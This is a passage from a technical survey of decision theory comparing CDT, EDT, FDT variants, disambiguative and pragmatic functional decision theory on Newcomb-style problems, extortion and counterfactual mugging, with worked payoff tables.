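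Cooper and colleagues extend this result to dependants that aren't copies. Their "generalised generalised thirding" multiplies the expected number of times a dependant acts by a weight that reflects how strongly it responds to the agent's policy. They prove that if F is differentiable, meaning it has no jumps or sharp corners, the policy that is best beforehand is compatible with CDT and these beliefs. A policy is compatible if and only if its expected utility beforehand has no positive rate of increase as probability begins to shift towards any act.

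The best policy always meets this condition, but others can meet it too. In one of the paper's examples, Theodora takes a drug that erases her memory and faces the dilemma twice, and she counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora does so at each awakening with probability

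F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

This is how Theodora would behave if, each time she woke, she ran three simulations of Dorothea and did what the majority did five times out of six. There would then be six simulated Dorotheas for one real one, so Dorothea gives a probability of 6/7 to being simulated. Three policies are compatible with CDT:

| Dorothea's chance of cooperating | Her expected utility beforehand |
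|---|---|
| 0% | 2.08 |
| About 36% | 1.68 |
| About 88% | 2.19 |

The last policy is the best available and the middle one is the worst. CDT permits all three, because each is a best response for an agent who expects to follow it. In the ordinary Newcomb problem with a perfect predictor, only one-boxing is compatible, so the agent can't settle on a bad policy there.

The result also requires dependants that randomise to do so independently each time they act, and Cooper and colleagues show that they can't drop this assumption. F must also have no sudden jumps, which rules out a predictor who leaves the box empty if the agent has any chance of taking both. They also prove that for at least one problem with a jump, no reasonable beliefs about one's position make the best policy compatible with CDT. Beliefs are "reasonable" if, whenever an exact copy of the agent might exist, she gives some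 probability to being that copy and believes that her choosing an act makes the copy more likely to do it, and if she never gives any probability to being in a position that can't arise.

A more basic objection is that the agent may know she isn't the simulation. A predictor who reads genes runs no simulation, and twins may wear shoes of different colours, so that each can tell who she is by looking down. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that if an agent can't be unsure whether she is her twin, CDT may be incompatible with the best policy. They therefore allow her to give some probability to being a person with different shoes, and suggest that perhaps she should identify with anything that will act exactly as she does. A causal theorist could reply that the agent can see her own shoes. The theorem establishes that CDT permits the best policy under some beliefs, but leaves open whether an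 agent has any other reason to hold them.

She also has to know F. Knowing F doesn't require logical counterfactuals, because F can record how she expects others to act given her own policy. But an updateless EDT agent needs the same kind of information.

### Disambiguative decision theory

Vanessa Kosoy presented disambiguative decision theory (DDT) at a conference on agent foundations in 2025. It comes out of infra-Bayesianism, an approach to learning in which a belief can be a whole set of probability distributions, with no probabilities assigned among them. DDT starts from three things:

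- Ω is the set of all the ways events might turn out, including what the agent does.
- Ω(π), for each policy π, is the event that the agent's behaviour is consistent with π. It contains every outcome in which she does nothing that π rules out.
- L is a loss function, which gives each outcome a number that is higher the worse the outcome is.

Applying FDT in this setting also requires a mapping that gives, for each policy π, a probability distribution over the outcomes in Ω(π). This distribution describes what would happen if the agent's policy were π, which is a logical counterfactual for every policy except her actual one. An FDT agent picks the policy whose distribution has the lowest expected loss.

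A DDT agent has a single belief B instead, which is a set of distributions. (Strictly, B can also contain distributions whose probabilities add up to less than 1.) Her rule is:

DDT: choose the policy π with the lowest value of max over θ in B of E_θ[ L × 1(Ω(π)) ].

Here 1(Ω(π)) is 1 for outcomes consistent with π and 0 for all others. For each distribution in B, the agent counts only the losses in outcomes consistent with π, and she then takes the largest total. Her belief is ambiguous about what she will do, and ignoring the other outcomes removes that ambiguity.

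To compare the two theories, Kosoy builds B out of FDT's own mapping. In effect, B contains all of the mapping's distributions without the labels that link each one to a policy. For counterfactual mugging there are two. In one, Omega foresees payment, and the agent gets $10,000 on heads and pays $100 on tails. In the other, Omega foresees a refusal, and she gets nothing either way. If loss is the amount by which she falls short of $10,000, the totals are:

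| Distribution | Loss counted for "pay" | Loss counted for "refuse" |
|---|---|---|
| Omega foresees payment | $5,050 | $0 |
| Omega foresees refusal | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Larger of the two | $5,050 | $10,000 |

She pays. In Newcomb's problem, with loss measured from $1,001,000, the totals are $11,000 for one box and $990,000 for two, so she takes one box. Against her twin, the totals are $1,000 for cooperating and $1,000,000 for defecting, so she cooperates. In these last two problems, each act appears in only one of the distributions, so she can tell which distribution goes with which act and does just as well without the labels.

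She does have to know that she and her twin act alike. If B also allowed outcomes in which they act differently, the worst result of cooperating would be a loss of $1,001,000 and the worst result of defecting would be $1,000,000, so she would defect. Kosoy argues that this requirement is still weaker than FDT's, because an agent can learn a belief such as B from experience, while it is unclear how to define FDT's counterfactuals rigorously.

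The missing labels matter in transparent Newcomb. Suppose the predictor is infallible and the agent always takes the $1,000 if the second box is empty. Two policies remain, which differ only in whether she also takes the $1,000 when the second box is full. If she would, she finds that box empty and takes the $1,000. The other policy also prescribes taking the $1,000 when the box is empty, so this outcome is consistent with both. Each policy therefore has a worst-case loss of $1,000,000, and DDT is indifferent between them.

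Kosoy's remedy is to add noise and repeat the problem. If the predictor sometimes fills the box even for an agent who would take both, then over many rounds such an agent will eventually see two full boxes and take them, which conflicts with the other policy. Kosoy states a theorem that DDT and FDT agree once a problem has been repeated enough times, provided that nothing in the problem depends on what the agent would do in a situation that has no chance of arising. Kosoy defends this condition as natural because a real agent is never certain which problem she faces, and if she observed something that had no chance of happening, she should conclude that she had misunderstood her situation.

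Unlike the other theories, DDT can give different advice if one adds the same amount to every loss. Suppose the predictor fills the second box 1% of the time for an agent who would take both boxes, and always fills it for one who wouldn't. In a single round, with loss measured from $1,001,000, both policies have a worst-case loss of $990,000. If one adds $1,000,000 to every loss, the worst case becomes $1,980,000 for leaving the $1,000 and $1,990,000 for taking both boxes, so the agent leaves the $1,000. Kosoy describes an idealised version, reached by adding ever larger amounts, that doesn't depend on the point from which loss is measured. But its advice can change abruptly with tiny changes in probability, and Kosoy suspects that this makes it impossible to combine with learning.

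Kosoy holds that FDT is ill-defined at a deeper level, so it may seem strange to judge DDT by its agreement with FDT. Kosoy therefore proposes another test: whether an agent would gain by binding herself in advance, if she could. An EDT agent who expects XOR blackmail would gain by binding herself to refuse. An agent following the idealised version of DDT would not, either there or in any other problem that meets the condition about situations with no chance of arising.

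## Pragmatic functional decision theory

The substitutes for logical counterfactuals in the previous section are all formal. A 2026 post on the Alignment Forum proposed using ordinary investigation instead. Its author agrees with critics such as the philosophers William MacAskill and Wolfgang Schwarz that FDT, as stated, depends on impossible suppositions and on an undefined notion of two algorithms being the same. But he or she thinks these faults are in the formulation, not in the underlying idea. The proposed replacement, pragmatic FDT (p-FDT), follows CDT unless the agent finds a testable match between her decision process and some other part of the world, and can gain by using it.

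### The four steps

A p-FDT agent decides as follows:

1. **Baseline.** She works out which act CDT recommends and what expected utility it has.
2. **Search.** She looks for likely matches between her decision process and parts of the world.
3. **Evaluate.** For each candidate match, she finds the best "input-output map", meaning a list of what she does on each input. She supposes that choosing a map for herself also sets the matching process. If the match has probability p, she gives weight p to the world responding in this way and weight 1 − p to the world behaving as the baseline calculation assumes.
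4. **Adopt or default.** A match is "exploitable" if its best map has a higher expected utility than the baseline. She acts on the exploitable match with the highest expected utility, or takes the CDT act if there is none.

Pragmatic functional decision theory starts from CDT because people mostly agree about what CDT recommends but still argue about EDT. On this view, CDT needs correcting because a CDT agent can't believe in a reliable predictor of herself. Suppose Omega forecasts her choice, runs the same forecast again after she has chosen, and then observes her act. She expects the two forecasts to agree, but she treats both as independent of her act, no matter how often she has seen both match it. The claim that she can't believe in a reliable predictor is a little too strong. She can believe that a predictor is right 99% of the time, but she holds the prediction fixed when she compares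 her options.

### What counts as a match

Write f for the agent's decision process and g for some other process. A match φ is a relabelling that pairs inputs of f with inputs of g, and outputs of f with outputs of g, so that

φ(f(x)) = g(φ(x)) for every input x that φ covers.

Running f and translating the answer gives the same result as translating the input and running g. For example, if the agent's options are "one box" and "two boxes", and a simulation of her prints 1 or 2, φ pairs "one box" with 1 and "two boxes" with 2. Mathematicians call this kind of relabelling an isomorphism.

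A match can be partial, since two negotiators from the same culture may respond alike to a low offer and have nothing else in common. An agent facing her copy in a prisoner's dilemma needs to know only that they will both cooperate or both defect, not whether their algorithms are the same in any deeper sense.

The author lists the means of finding matches roughly in order of cost:

- An agent can identify herself with a near-exact copy or a faithful simulation almost without checking.
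- Identical code on two machines computes the same function, barring hardware faults, overflow and the like.
- Different code can do the same task, as two sorting programs do.
- Two processes may agree only on the part of their behaviour that matters to the decision.
- If the agent can't look inside a process, she can feed it many inputs and hunt for one where it diverges from her own.
- If someone claims to be a predictor, she can check the track record and run randomised trials.

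The search can fail even when a useful match exists. p-FDT allows this because an agent who assumed she could always find a match would run into contradictions, such as when a match exists only if she can't find it. Agents with different abilities may therefore decide differently, and under p-FDT none of them is mistaken.

The equation for a match is too weak to justify the third step. It states only that f and g agree, while the third step assumes that g would change if the agent chose a different f. For example, a stranger in another building might happen to take one box when the agent does. Their behaviour would satisfy the equation, but they would still have taken one box if the agent had taken two. The agent therefore needs evidence that g varies with f, not only that they agree.

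When a predictor reads genes, the author says we can establish a match only by seeing the gene change with the agent's decision. But the prisoner's twin doesn't meet this standard either. If an experimenter reprogrammed one twin, the other would not change. p-FDT accepts the twin because both twins run the same code, and so it relies on something very like FDT's subjunctive dependence.

The author sketches a defence in a footnote. Comparing options always involves supposing that one does something one won't do. An agent who reasons far enough from such a false supposition reaches a contradiction, from which anything follows. p-FDT's rules are meant to be rigid enough to stop her before she gets that far. Once she has found a match, she calculates as if she had an operator that sets f and its matching process together, much as Pearl's operator sets an act and ignores its causes. The author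 admits that p-FDT still breaks down in some cases, such as when Omega rewards an agent for choosing her second-best option.

### Its answers

The post applies the four steps to five familiar cases:

| Problem | Is there an exploitable match? | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb, predictor simulates the agent | Yes, with the simulation | One box |
| Newcomb, predictor reads a gene | No match | Two boxes |
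| Prisoner's dilemma against a copy | Yes, with the copy | Cooperate |
| Stag hunt against a copy, where CDT already says "stag" | A match, but nothing to gain | Stag |
| Smoking lesion | No match | Smoke |

(In a stag hunt, two hunters do best if both go after a stag, but a hunter who goes after one alone gets nothing, while a hare is a safe, smaller prize.)

In the gene case, updateless EDT's agent takes one box, while p-FDT's agent takes both and hopes that she has the right gene. The gene correlates 99.9% with two-boxing, but p-FDT gives that correlation no weight. Many other predictors fall between these two, and the advice changes more than once across that range.

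The paper argues that EDT is treated unfairly in the smoking lesion problem because the EDT agent doesn't know about the lesion. In the usual version, the agent knows that the lesion exists but not whether she has it.

An agent must also be able to carry out the map she picks. In Parfit's hitchhiker, she would get the ride if she seemed trustworthy, but few people can fake trustworthiness well enough. The best map available to her may be one in which she becomes willing to pay, perhaps by dwelling on her gratitude to the driver.

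### Newcomb's problem with numbers

The paper gives no figures for Newcomb's problem, but the four steps are specific enough to derive them. Let p be the probability that the predictor's simulation matches the agent, and let c be her baseline credence that the opaque box is full. Assume that a matching simulation never errs, and that c is the same whether or not the match is real.

- Baseline (two boxes): c × $1,000,000 + $1,000
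- One box: p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × c × $1,000,000

Subtracting the first line from the second leaves p × (1 − c) × $1,000,000 − $1,000. So one-boxing beats the baseline only if

p × (1 − c) > 0.001.

An agent who thinks the box is probably empty needs very little confidence in the match. But if c is 0.999 or more, she takes both boxes even when she is certain that the predictor has simulated her perfectly. With p at 1:

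| What she expects of herself | c | Baseline | One box | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To take two boxes | 0 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | One box |
| Either, with equal probability | 0.5 | $501,000 | $1,000,000 | One box |
| To take one box | 1 | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 | Two boxes |

The last row is the awkward case, because an agent who has read that p-FDT takes one box has good reason to expect that she will take one box. Her confidence that the box is full then makes the baseline look better by $1,000, so she defaults to CDT. If she foresees that, she concludes that the box is empty, and one-boxing looks better again. She is in the same position as the CDT agent in Damascus, who had a reason to switch whichever option she leaned toward. Her two options look equally good only when she is 99.9% confident that she will one-box.

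One-boxing is still worth less than the baseline when the predictor is imperfect. If he is right 99% of the time and she expects to take one box, c is 0.99, so the baseline is worth $991,000 and one-boxing $990,000. The twin's dilemma has the same payoffs, with c as the agent's credence that her twin cooperates, so she defects even when she is confident that they will both cooperate.

The post doesn't specify a value for c. Its remark that making Omega expect one-boxing is very valuable makes sense only if Omega wouldn't otherwise expect it, which suggests a low c. One could require the agent to use the credence of a committed CDT agent, who knows that she will take both boxes and that Omega has probably foreseen it. p-FDT then recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, but it still fails in a case that its author uses as an objection to CDT.

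Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer published this case in 2021. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. The seller has put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer wouldn't take, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. She predicted that he would take at most one box, so he must think at least one of them has a 50% or better chance of holding $3. CDT values that box at $1.50 or more, an expected profit of at least $0.50. But whichever box he buys holds $3 only 25% of the time, so he loses $0.25 on average.

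A p-FDT buyer who is sure that the seller's prediction matches his decision process does no better. The best map under the match is to buy nothing, which is worth $0. The baseline is worth at least $0.50 when calculated with CDT, so the match isn't exploitable. He therefore defaults to CDT and buys, whatever he believes about the boxes. He also turns down Arif Ahmed's coin, which could save him from Death, because the baseline is again worth more when calculated with CDT.

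The fourth step makes an inconsistent comparison because it values the rival maps as if the predictor responds to them, but the CDT act as if he doesn't. An obvious fix is to value every option in the same way. If the match is real, taking two boxes leaves the opaque box empty and yields $1,000. One-boxing is then better by p × $1,000,000 − $1,000, so the agent takes one box whenever p is above 0.001, whatever the value of c. With this fix, the buyer who is sure of the match keeps his money, and the man in Damascus buys the coin.

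This repair fits the author's footnote about setting f and its matching process together, since two-boxing is also a choice of f. But CDT then no longer provides a separate baseline, because its recommended act is just one of several options. The agent reasons like an FDT agent who assigns probability p to the arrow between her function and the prediction.

Another weakness of the fourth step is that the agent assesses matches one at a time. Suppose there is an even chance that a Newcomb predictor has simulated her and, separately, an even chance that a second predictor has. The second predictor imposes a $2,000,000 fine on anyone he expects to one-box. Assessed alone, the first match makes one-boxing worth $500,000 if c is zero, while the second offers nothing to exploit. The agent therefore acts on the first match and one-boxes, with an expected loss of $500,000. She avoids this only if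 she treats the two predictors as parts of a single match.

### Before or after the observation

An input-output map tells the agent what to do on every input, so she would naturally compare maps before any input arrives, as in policy-level FDT. A CDT baseline, however, conditions on what she has seen. In Newcomb's problem this makes no difference, but in transparent Newcomb it settles the answer. Suppose she is certain of the match, the predictor is right 99% of the time, and she sees that the second box is full. One map is to leave the $1,000 if the box is full and take it if the box is empty:

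| When she assesses them | That map | CDT baseline | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both before looking | $990,010 | $11,000 | One box |
| Both after looking | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | Two boxes |
| Map before, baseline after | $990,010 | $1,001,000 | Two boxes |

The $11,000 figure depends on the predictor usually foreseeing a CDT agent's choice. The third row is perhaps the most literal reading of the four steps, though it mixes two standpoints. The author seems to favour the first row. The post defends FDT's willingness to accept a terrible loss in a rare case, such as the Bomb problem, because the same policy does well in nearly all other cases. That defence works only for an agent who judges policies from the standpoint it had before the observation.

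The author relates the difficulty to a distinction between two kinds of predictor. A "straight" predictor forecasts what the agent will do and changes nothing that she can see. A "counterfactual" predictor forecasts what she would do in a situation that may never arise, as in transparent Newcomb, Parfit's hitchhiker and counterfactual mugging. The author compares the counterfactual predictor to the proposer in the ultimatum game, who offers a way to split some money. If the other player rejects the offer, neither gets anything. The proposer makes a fair offer because he expects the other player to reject a greedy one. Game theorists have long disagreed about whether to carry out such a rejection when it only loses money, and the author doesn't think the word "rational" settles the dispute.

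That may be right, but an agent still has to choose, and the four steps don't determine her choice. The hitchhiker who applies them in the desert decides to pay, but if she applies them again in the city, counting only what can still happen, she keeps the money. Becoming grateful to the driver solves her problem by changing what she wants, which would work equally well for a CDT agent.

### Extortion

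The author writes that when other agents try to use predictions to extort something from a p-FDT agent, she declines to act on the match and defaults to CDT. Whether this protects her depends on the kind of extortion.

Acting like a CDT agent doesn't protect a p-FDT agent from the blackmailer whose program publishes damaging material, since CDT agents pay him. A standard FDT agent is protected by the link between her response and the blackmailer's forecast of it, which a p-FDT agent is supposed to ignore.

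Defaulting to CDT does help against a different scheme. Suppose an extortionist announces that yesterday he forecast whether the agent would pay him $1,000 today, and that he destroyed $1,000,000 of her property if he expected her to refuse. The harm is already done or avoided, so a CDT agent refuses. But these are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem with $1,001,000 subtracted from each:

| | He expected her to pay | He expected her to refuse |
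|---|---|---|
| Pay | −$1,000 | −$1,001,000 |
| Refuse | $0 | −$1,000,000 |

The four steps therefore lead her to pay in counterfactual mugging whenever they would lead her to take one box in Newcomb's problem. She can take one box and still refuse to pay only if she has a reason to treat the two predictors differently.

One reason is that the extortionist set up the scheme because he expected to profit, and he might not have bothered with an agent known to ignore such schemes. If his decision to begin depends on a forecast of her policy, that is a second match, and refusing may be the best map once she takes it into account. She would then still be using matches, and would refuse because she had found a better one to exploit.

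In a forum comment, Nicolas Macé describes a problem with a perfect predictor as a game in which the decision-maker moves first and the predictor observes the move and makes the best response. Economists call the first player the Stackelberg leader and the second the follower. An agent who refuses all blackmail acts as the leader. An extortionist who commits to carrying out his threats, whatever he expects her to do, tries to make her the follower, and a follower does best by paying. The four steps do not determine which of them leads.

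A correspondent whom MIRI quoted in 2017 suggested that game theorists would solve problems with predictors correctly once the problems were specified in enough detail. For extortion, the missing detail is who committed to what, and in what order.

### Programs that read each other's code

The author cites a branch of game theory as evidence that one can study correlations between decision processes without metaphysics. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz built on a 1988 idea of J. V. Howard's to analyse games in which each player submits a program that can read the other's source code. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player can submit "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise defect". If both do so, both programs cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting a different program. But the arrangement is fragile, since an extra space in one program makes both defect.

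Later work removed this dependence on identical text. Barasz and colleagues (2014) studied programs that search for proofs about each other, including one that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. A theorem of the logician Martin Löb implies that two such programs cooperate even if different people wrote them. Andrew Critch extended the result in 2019 to programs with limited time to search. In the same year Oesterheld replaced the proofs with simulation. His program usually simulates its opponent and copies its action, but with a small probability it cooperates without simulating, which keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever.

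These results support p-FDT's claim that a match can be useful without being exact. They don't show how to value an inexact match, because the players in these games face an easier decision. Each player chooses a program before play begins, and the other player's program then reads it. Her choice physically changes what the other program reads, so even a CDT agent has a reason to submit a program that cooperates. But a p-FDT agent in Newcomb's problem chooses after the predictor has examined her.

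Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass come closer to her situation with their "translucent" players, who believe that if they switched strategies, their opponents might detect it and switch too. Halpern and Pass assume this belief and work out what follows from it, but they leave open when an agent should hold it.

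## First dispute: should the agent pay in counterfactual mugging?

In counterfactual mugging, Omega tosses a fair coin, it lands tails, and Omega asks the agent for $100. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000 if it had predicted that she would pay on tails. Theories that recommend paying use the policy's expected value before the toss, which is $4,950. Theories that recommend refusing compare her options after the toss, when paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0. Nobody disputes either calculation, and nearly everyone agrees that an agent who can bind herself to paying before the toss should do so. The dispute is over whether an agent should pay if she first hears of the offer after the coin has landed.

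Standard FDT, policy-level FDT, updateless EDT, updateless CDT and disambiguative decision theory pay, while plain EDT, plain CDT and updateful FDT refuse. (A CDT agent also pays if she thinks she may be Omega's simulation and cares about the real agent's winnings.)

Under pragmatic FDT, the agent should pay in some cases and refuse in others. Let p be the probability that Omega's forecast matches the agent's decision process, and suppose that Omega would expect her to refuse if there were no match.

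- Judged before the toss, paying is worth p × $5,000 − $50 and refusing is worth $0. She pays if p exceeds 1%.
- Judged after tails, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0, whatever p is. She refuses even if she is certain of the match.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, the post that proposes the theory, describes the dispute as one between critics, who judge the branch, and defenders, who judge the policy.

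### The case for paying

Suppose an agent expects to meet Omega tomorrow, and somebody offers today to turn her into a person who pays. By ordinary expected utility she should accept, since the change raises her expected winnings by $4,950. A commenter on Abram Demski's forum post *Two Types of Updatelessness* concludes that theories under which agents refuse to pay aren't worth studying, because an AI that could rewrite itself would soon abandon them. A theory is "reflectively consistent" if its followers would have no such reason to abandon it.

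Supporters of paying add that thinking about decision theory is a way of planning ahead. Someone reading about Omega today hasn't seen a coin land. She can see that people who would pay do better on average than people who would refuse, and she can decide now how she will respond. If Omega later reports tails, she has already allowed for that result. A shopper may sensibly turn back on learning that the shop is closed, but it would be odd to do so if she had planned to go even if it was closed. An agent who approves of paying on tails and then refuses when the coin lands tails reverses her plan in a similar way.

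A comment on another post, *Applying the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma to Logical Uncertainty*, restates the problem as a more familiar card game, with a player in place of Omega. Alice draws a High or a Low card with equal probability and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability that it is High. Suppose she loses the square of that probability, in dollars. If she draws a Low card, she does best to show it, because Bob then says zero and she loses nothing. But if she always shows Low cards, Bob knows that a hidden card is High, so she loses $1 on every High card, or 50 cents a round on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says one half and she loses 25 cents a round. Hiding a Low card is like paying Omega, because it costs her 25 cents when she has drawn Low but reduces what she would have lost if she had drawn High.

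The post's author replied that in a single round Alice has no real reason to hide a Low card unless Bob is a powerful predictor. That seems right, because Bob has to learn her policy somehow. If he learns it from earlier rounds, hiding a Low card now helps her in later ones, and even someone who refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging can approve of that. If there is only one round, Bob needs predictive powers like Omega's, and the case is no more familiar than the original.

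### The case for refusing

The refuser argues that the coin has already landed, and she knows that the $10,000 belongs to an outcome that didn't happen. Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* stipulates that, whatever the agent does, "nothing else will happen differently in reality as a result". She grants that being a refuser would have cost her $10,000 if the coin had landed heads. But she denies that this gives her a reason to hand over money now, so repeating the $4,950 calculation doesn't answer her.

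Wolfgang Schwarz's general view of choice supports her. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, which concerns sequences of choices, he argues that an agent should do as well as she can in her present situation and treat her own future acts like somebody else's. Two prisoners who both defect would have done better if both had cooperated, but neither chose wrongly, because neither could bring that about alone. If we extend this view to the past, the agent after tails can treat her earlier self's wish that she pay as another person's wish.

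A refuser can also explain why she might take one box in Newcomb's problem and still keep her $100. If she takes one box, she finds that she was in effect committed to doing so, and she is glad because the million is there. In counterfactual mugging, once the coin has landed tails, she would rather find that she was never committed to paying, and if she refuses, she does find that. So her present interests can support the rule "act as though you had committed yourself" in Newcomb's problem, but not in counterfactual mugging after tails.

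*Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* answers the argument from commitment by separating wise decisions from desirable dispositions, as causal theorists do, and holds that decision theory concerns only decisions. A commenter objected that this was an attempt to "define your way to victory". The objection is fair, but it applies equally to anyone who defines a rational choice as one the agent would have endorsed in advance.

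### Two charges of circularity

Each side accuses the other of assuming what it has to prove. Supporters of paying argue that agents who pay do better on average. Refusers reply that this average includes what happens on heads, and the dispute is over whether heads should still count. Their own argument is that heads didn't happen, but supporters answer that this justifies ignoring heads only if one already accepts that the agent should update on the coin flip before choosing.

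Supporters believe they can escape the circle because their argument starts from the updating agent's own standpoint. Before the toss, an agent who updates wants to stop, but an agent who doesn't update never wants to start. Refusers can accept this for future offers and still say that it doesn't apply to the case Nesov described. Supporters answer that anyone who can understand the offer has had some chance to think about such offers beforehand. But some of them concede that this argument counts only against an agent who never stops refusing, and not against one who turns Omega down a few times before she learns better. An agent whom Omega approaches only once might therefore refuse without making a mistake.

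The argument from commitment also supports less than it seems to, because it depends on when the agent gets her chance to bind herself. Suppose that Omega's forecast is always accurate and takes account of any binding:

| When she could bind herself to pay | Would a CDT agent? | Would an EDT agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Before Omega's forecast, not knowing how the coin lands | Yes | Yes |
| After the forecast, still not knowing how the coin lands | No | Yes |
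| After learning that it landed tails | No | No |

In the middle row, the CDT agent thinks it is too late to influence the forecast, so binding herself would only cost her $50 on average. The EDT agent would bind herself, because she takes her willingness to be bound as evidence that Omega predicted payment. The bottom row is the agent's actual position in counterfactual mugging, and neither agent would bind herself there. The argument applies to her only if she should choose as she would have wished from a standpoint she no longer occupies and perhaps never used. Refusers deny this, and supporters haven't shown that the denial is incoherent. They have shown that an agent who refuses makes less money on average whenever she could have seen the offer coming.

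Someone who can't decide which side is right might hedge. Let w be her confidence that the standpoint before the toss is correct. If she compares an expected gain of $4,950 on that view with a certain loss of $100 on the other, she should pay when w × $4,950 exceeds (1 − w) × $100, or when w is above about 2%. This is useful to a person who meets Omega, but it assumes that she can weigh dollars under one theory against dollars under another, and it doesn't establish which theory is true.

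### The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma

Chris Leong and a forum member called Cousin_it independently devised a case in which refusing seems to fail on the refuser's own terms. Omega tosses a coin and tells the agent how it landed. Whichever side comes up, Omega asks her for $100. It then pays her $10,000 if it predicts that she would have paid had the coin landed the other way. With a perfect predictor, her policy fixes her winnings:

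| Policy | If heads | If tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay on both | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay on heads only | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay on tails only | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Refuse on both | $0 | $0 |

The table has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma between the agent who sees heads and the agent who would have seen tails, although only one of them ever exists. If the coin lands heads, the agent gets $100 more by refusing, whatever she would have done on tails. But if she would reason this way after either result, she ends up with $0 instead of $9,900 however the coin lands. In the original problem, a refuser who sees tails can say that she kept her $100 and lost nothing real, whereas here an agent who would refuse either way actually misses out on $9,900.

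A CDT agent refuses and gets nothing. A standard FDT agent who sees heads chooses F(heads) and still counts the worlds where the coin lands tails. Setting F(heads) to "pay" costs her $100 on heads and earns her $10,000 on tails. This again raises her expected payoff by $4,950, whatever F(tails) is, so she pays. She also pays on tails, and so nets $9,900.

As with the guard and the inmate, choosing a whole policy doesn't help an agent who updates first. After seeing heads, she prefers the policy "refuse on heads, pay on tails", and after seeing tails, she prefers the opposite policy, so she refuses either way and gets nothing.

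*Applying the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma to Logical Uncertainty* takes the case to suggest that it is a mistake to consider only the branch one is in. The commenter who offered the card game disagreed, because an agent can pay without caring about any other branch. Suppose that she sees heads and conditions on it. Omega's forecast is part of the actual world, and her choice may be evidence of it. Let a be the probability that she would have paid on tails, given that she pays on heads, and b the same probability given that she refuses. By EDT's rule she pays if

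(a − b) × $10,000 > $100,

that is, if a exceeds b by more than one percentage point. Most people respond to heads and tails in much the same way, so this is easy to satisfy. Such an agent gets $9,900 while updating on everything she sees.

Making the two requests different could weaken this link, but the EDT agent still pays unless the difference removes nearly all of the correlation. Suppose Omega asks for $200 on tails and $100 on heads. Someone who pays on heads might refuse to pay $200 on tails, so her two responses needn't match. But the agent needs a gap of only one percentage point on heads and two on tails to pay.

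Leong later revised the case in *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*. Omega predicts what the agent would do if the coin had landed the other way and seals the prediction in an envelope. It then asks her for $1. If the prediction is "refuse", Omega does $1,000,000 worth of damage to her. One commenter said he would refuse, arguing that his punishment depended entirely on a version of him that doesn't exist. Another replied that the envelope does exist, that the damage would be real, and that Omega could foresee the refusal he had just announced.

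The revision makes the loss more vivid, but it is a weaker argument against updating. An EDT agent now pays if a exceeds b by more than one in a million, so even a tiny correlation is enough. Replacing a reward with a threat also complicates the case, because some people refuse threats to discourage future ones. Leong replied by stipulating that nobody will ever find out, that the agent can't deter Omega and that Omega will never do anything like this again.

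The case therefore refutes an agent who updates and also treats her other response as fixed, but not everyone who refuses to pay in the original problem. A person who pays in this case because she expects a real $10,000 can consistently refuse in the original, where no real $10,000 is available. At most, she can no longer defend that refusal by saying it never matters what she would have done if the coin had landed the other way.

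### Caring less about what did not happen

Leong's revision was a response to a remark by Scott Garrabrant, who thinks that expected utility theory rests on a mistake. As far as Garrabrant knows, every argument for it assumes that an agent who makes an observation stops caring about the possible worlds in which the observation came out differently. Updating can then be described as a change in what the agent values, where the other worlds keep their old probability but she no longer cares what happens in them. The usual description is that she has ruled those worlds out.

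If updating is a matter of caring, it can come in degrees. Let w be the weight that the agent gives to outcomes her evidence has ruled out, compared with a weight of 1 for outcomes it hasn't. A full updater has w = 0 and a fully updateless agent has w = 1. With a fair coin, an agent who sees tails pays a price C for a reward R when

w × R > C.

At the usual stakes of $10,000 against $100, she pays if w is above 0.01. Someone who cares fifty times less about the side of the coin that didn't come up therefore pays, just like someone who cares about both sides equally. At stakes of $101 against $100, the two choose differently, because she pays only if w is above about 0.99. A fully updateless agent still pays, since its expected gain before the coin flip is 50 cents.

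Many people who would pay at the usual stakes would probably refuse at these, but that doesn't prove that they hold a middle position. Before the toss, the offer is a bet that wins $101 or loses $100 with equal probability, and cautious people turn down such bets whatever they think about updating. A test for partial caring would have to state the stakes in utility, which already accounts for caution about money.

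Partial caring leaves an agent reflectively inconsistent but limits how much money she can expect to lose as a result. If w = 0.5 and the price is $100, she refuses to pay on tails when the reward is below $200. Before the toss, she would have wanted to pay for any reward above $100, so she has a reason to bind herself when the reward is between $100 and $200. Binding herself is worth half the difference between the reward and the price, which is less than $50 in this range. For a full updater, the expected loss has no limit, because she refuses to pay however large the reward is.

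Another compromise divides the agent's values by whom they concern. Her concern for other people stays as it was before the toss, while her concern for herself changes with what she observes. She would then pay Omega from a famine-relief fund if the $10,000 would have gone to the same fund, but keep her own $100 if the $10,000 would have gone to her. This fits ordinary selfishness fairly well, but it gives her earlier self a motive to interfere, because before the toss she cared equally about how she would fare on heads and on tails. An agent who justifies refusing by her values therefore answers the charge that she reasons badly, but she now has a different problem, which is that her values change in a way she can foresee and would like to prevent.

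### When the coin is a digit of pi

Logical counterfactual mugging replaces the coin with a mathematical fact. Omega chooses one that the agent can't calculate, such as whether the 10,000th digit of pi is even or odd. Omega tells her that the digit is even and asks for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given her $10,000, provided it predicted that she would pay on hearing "even".

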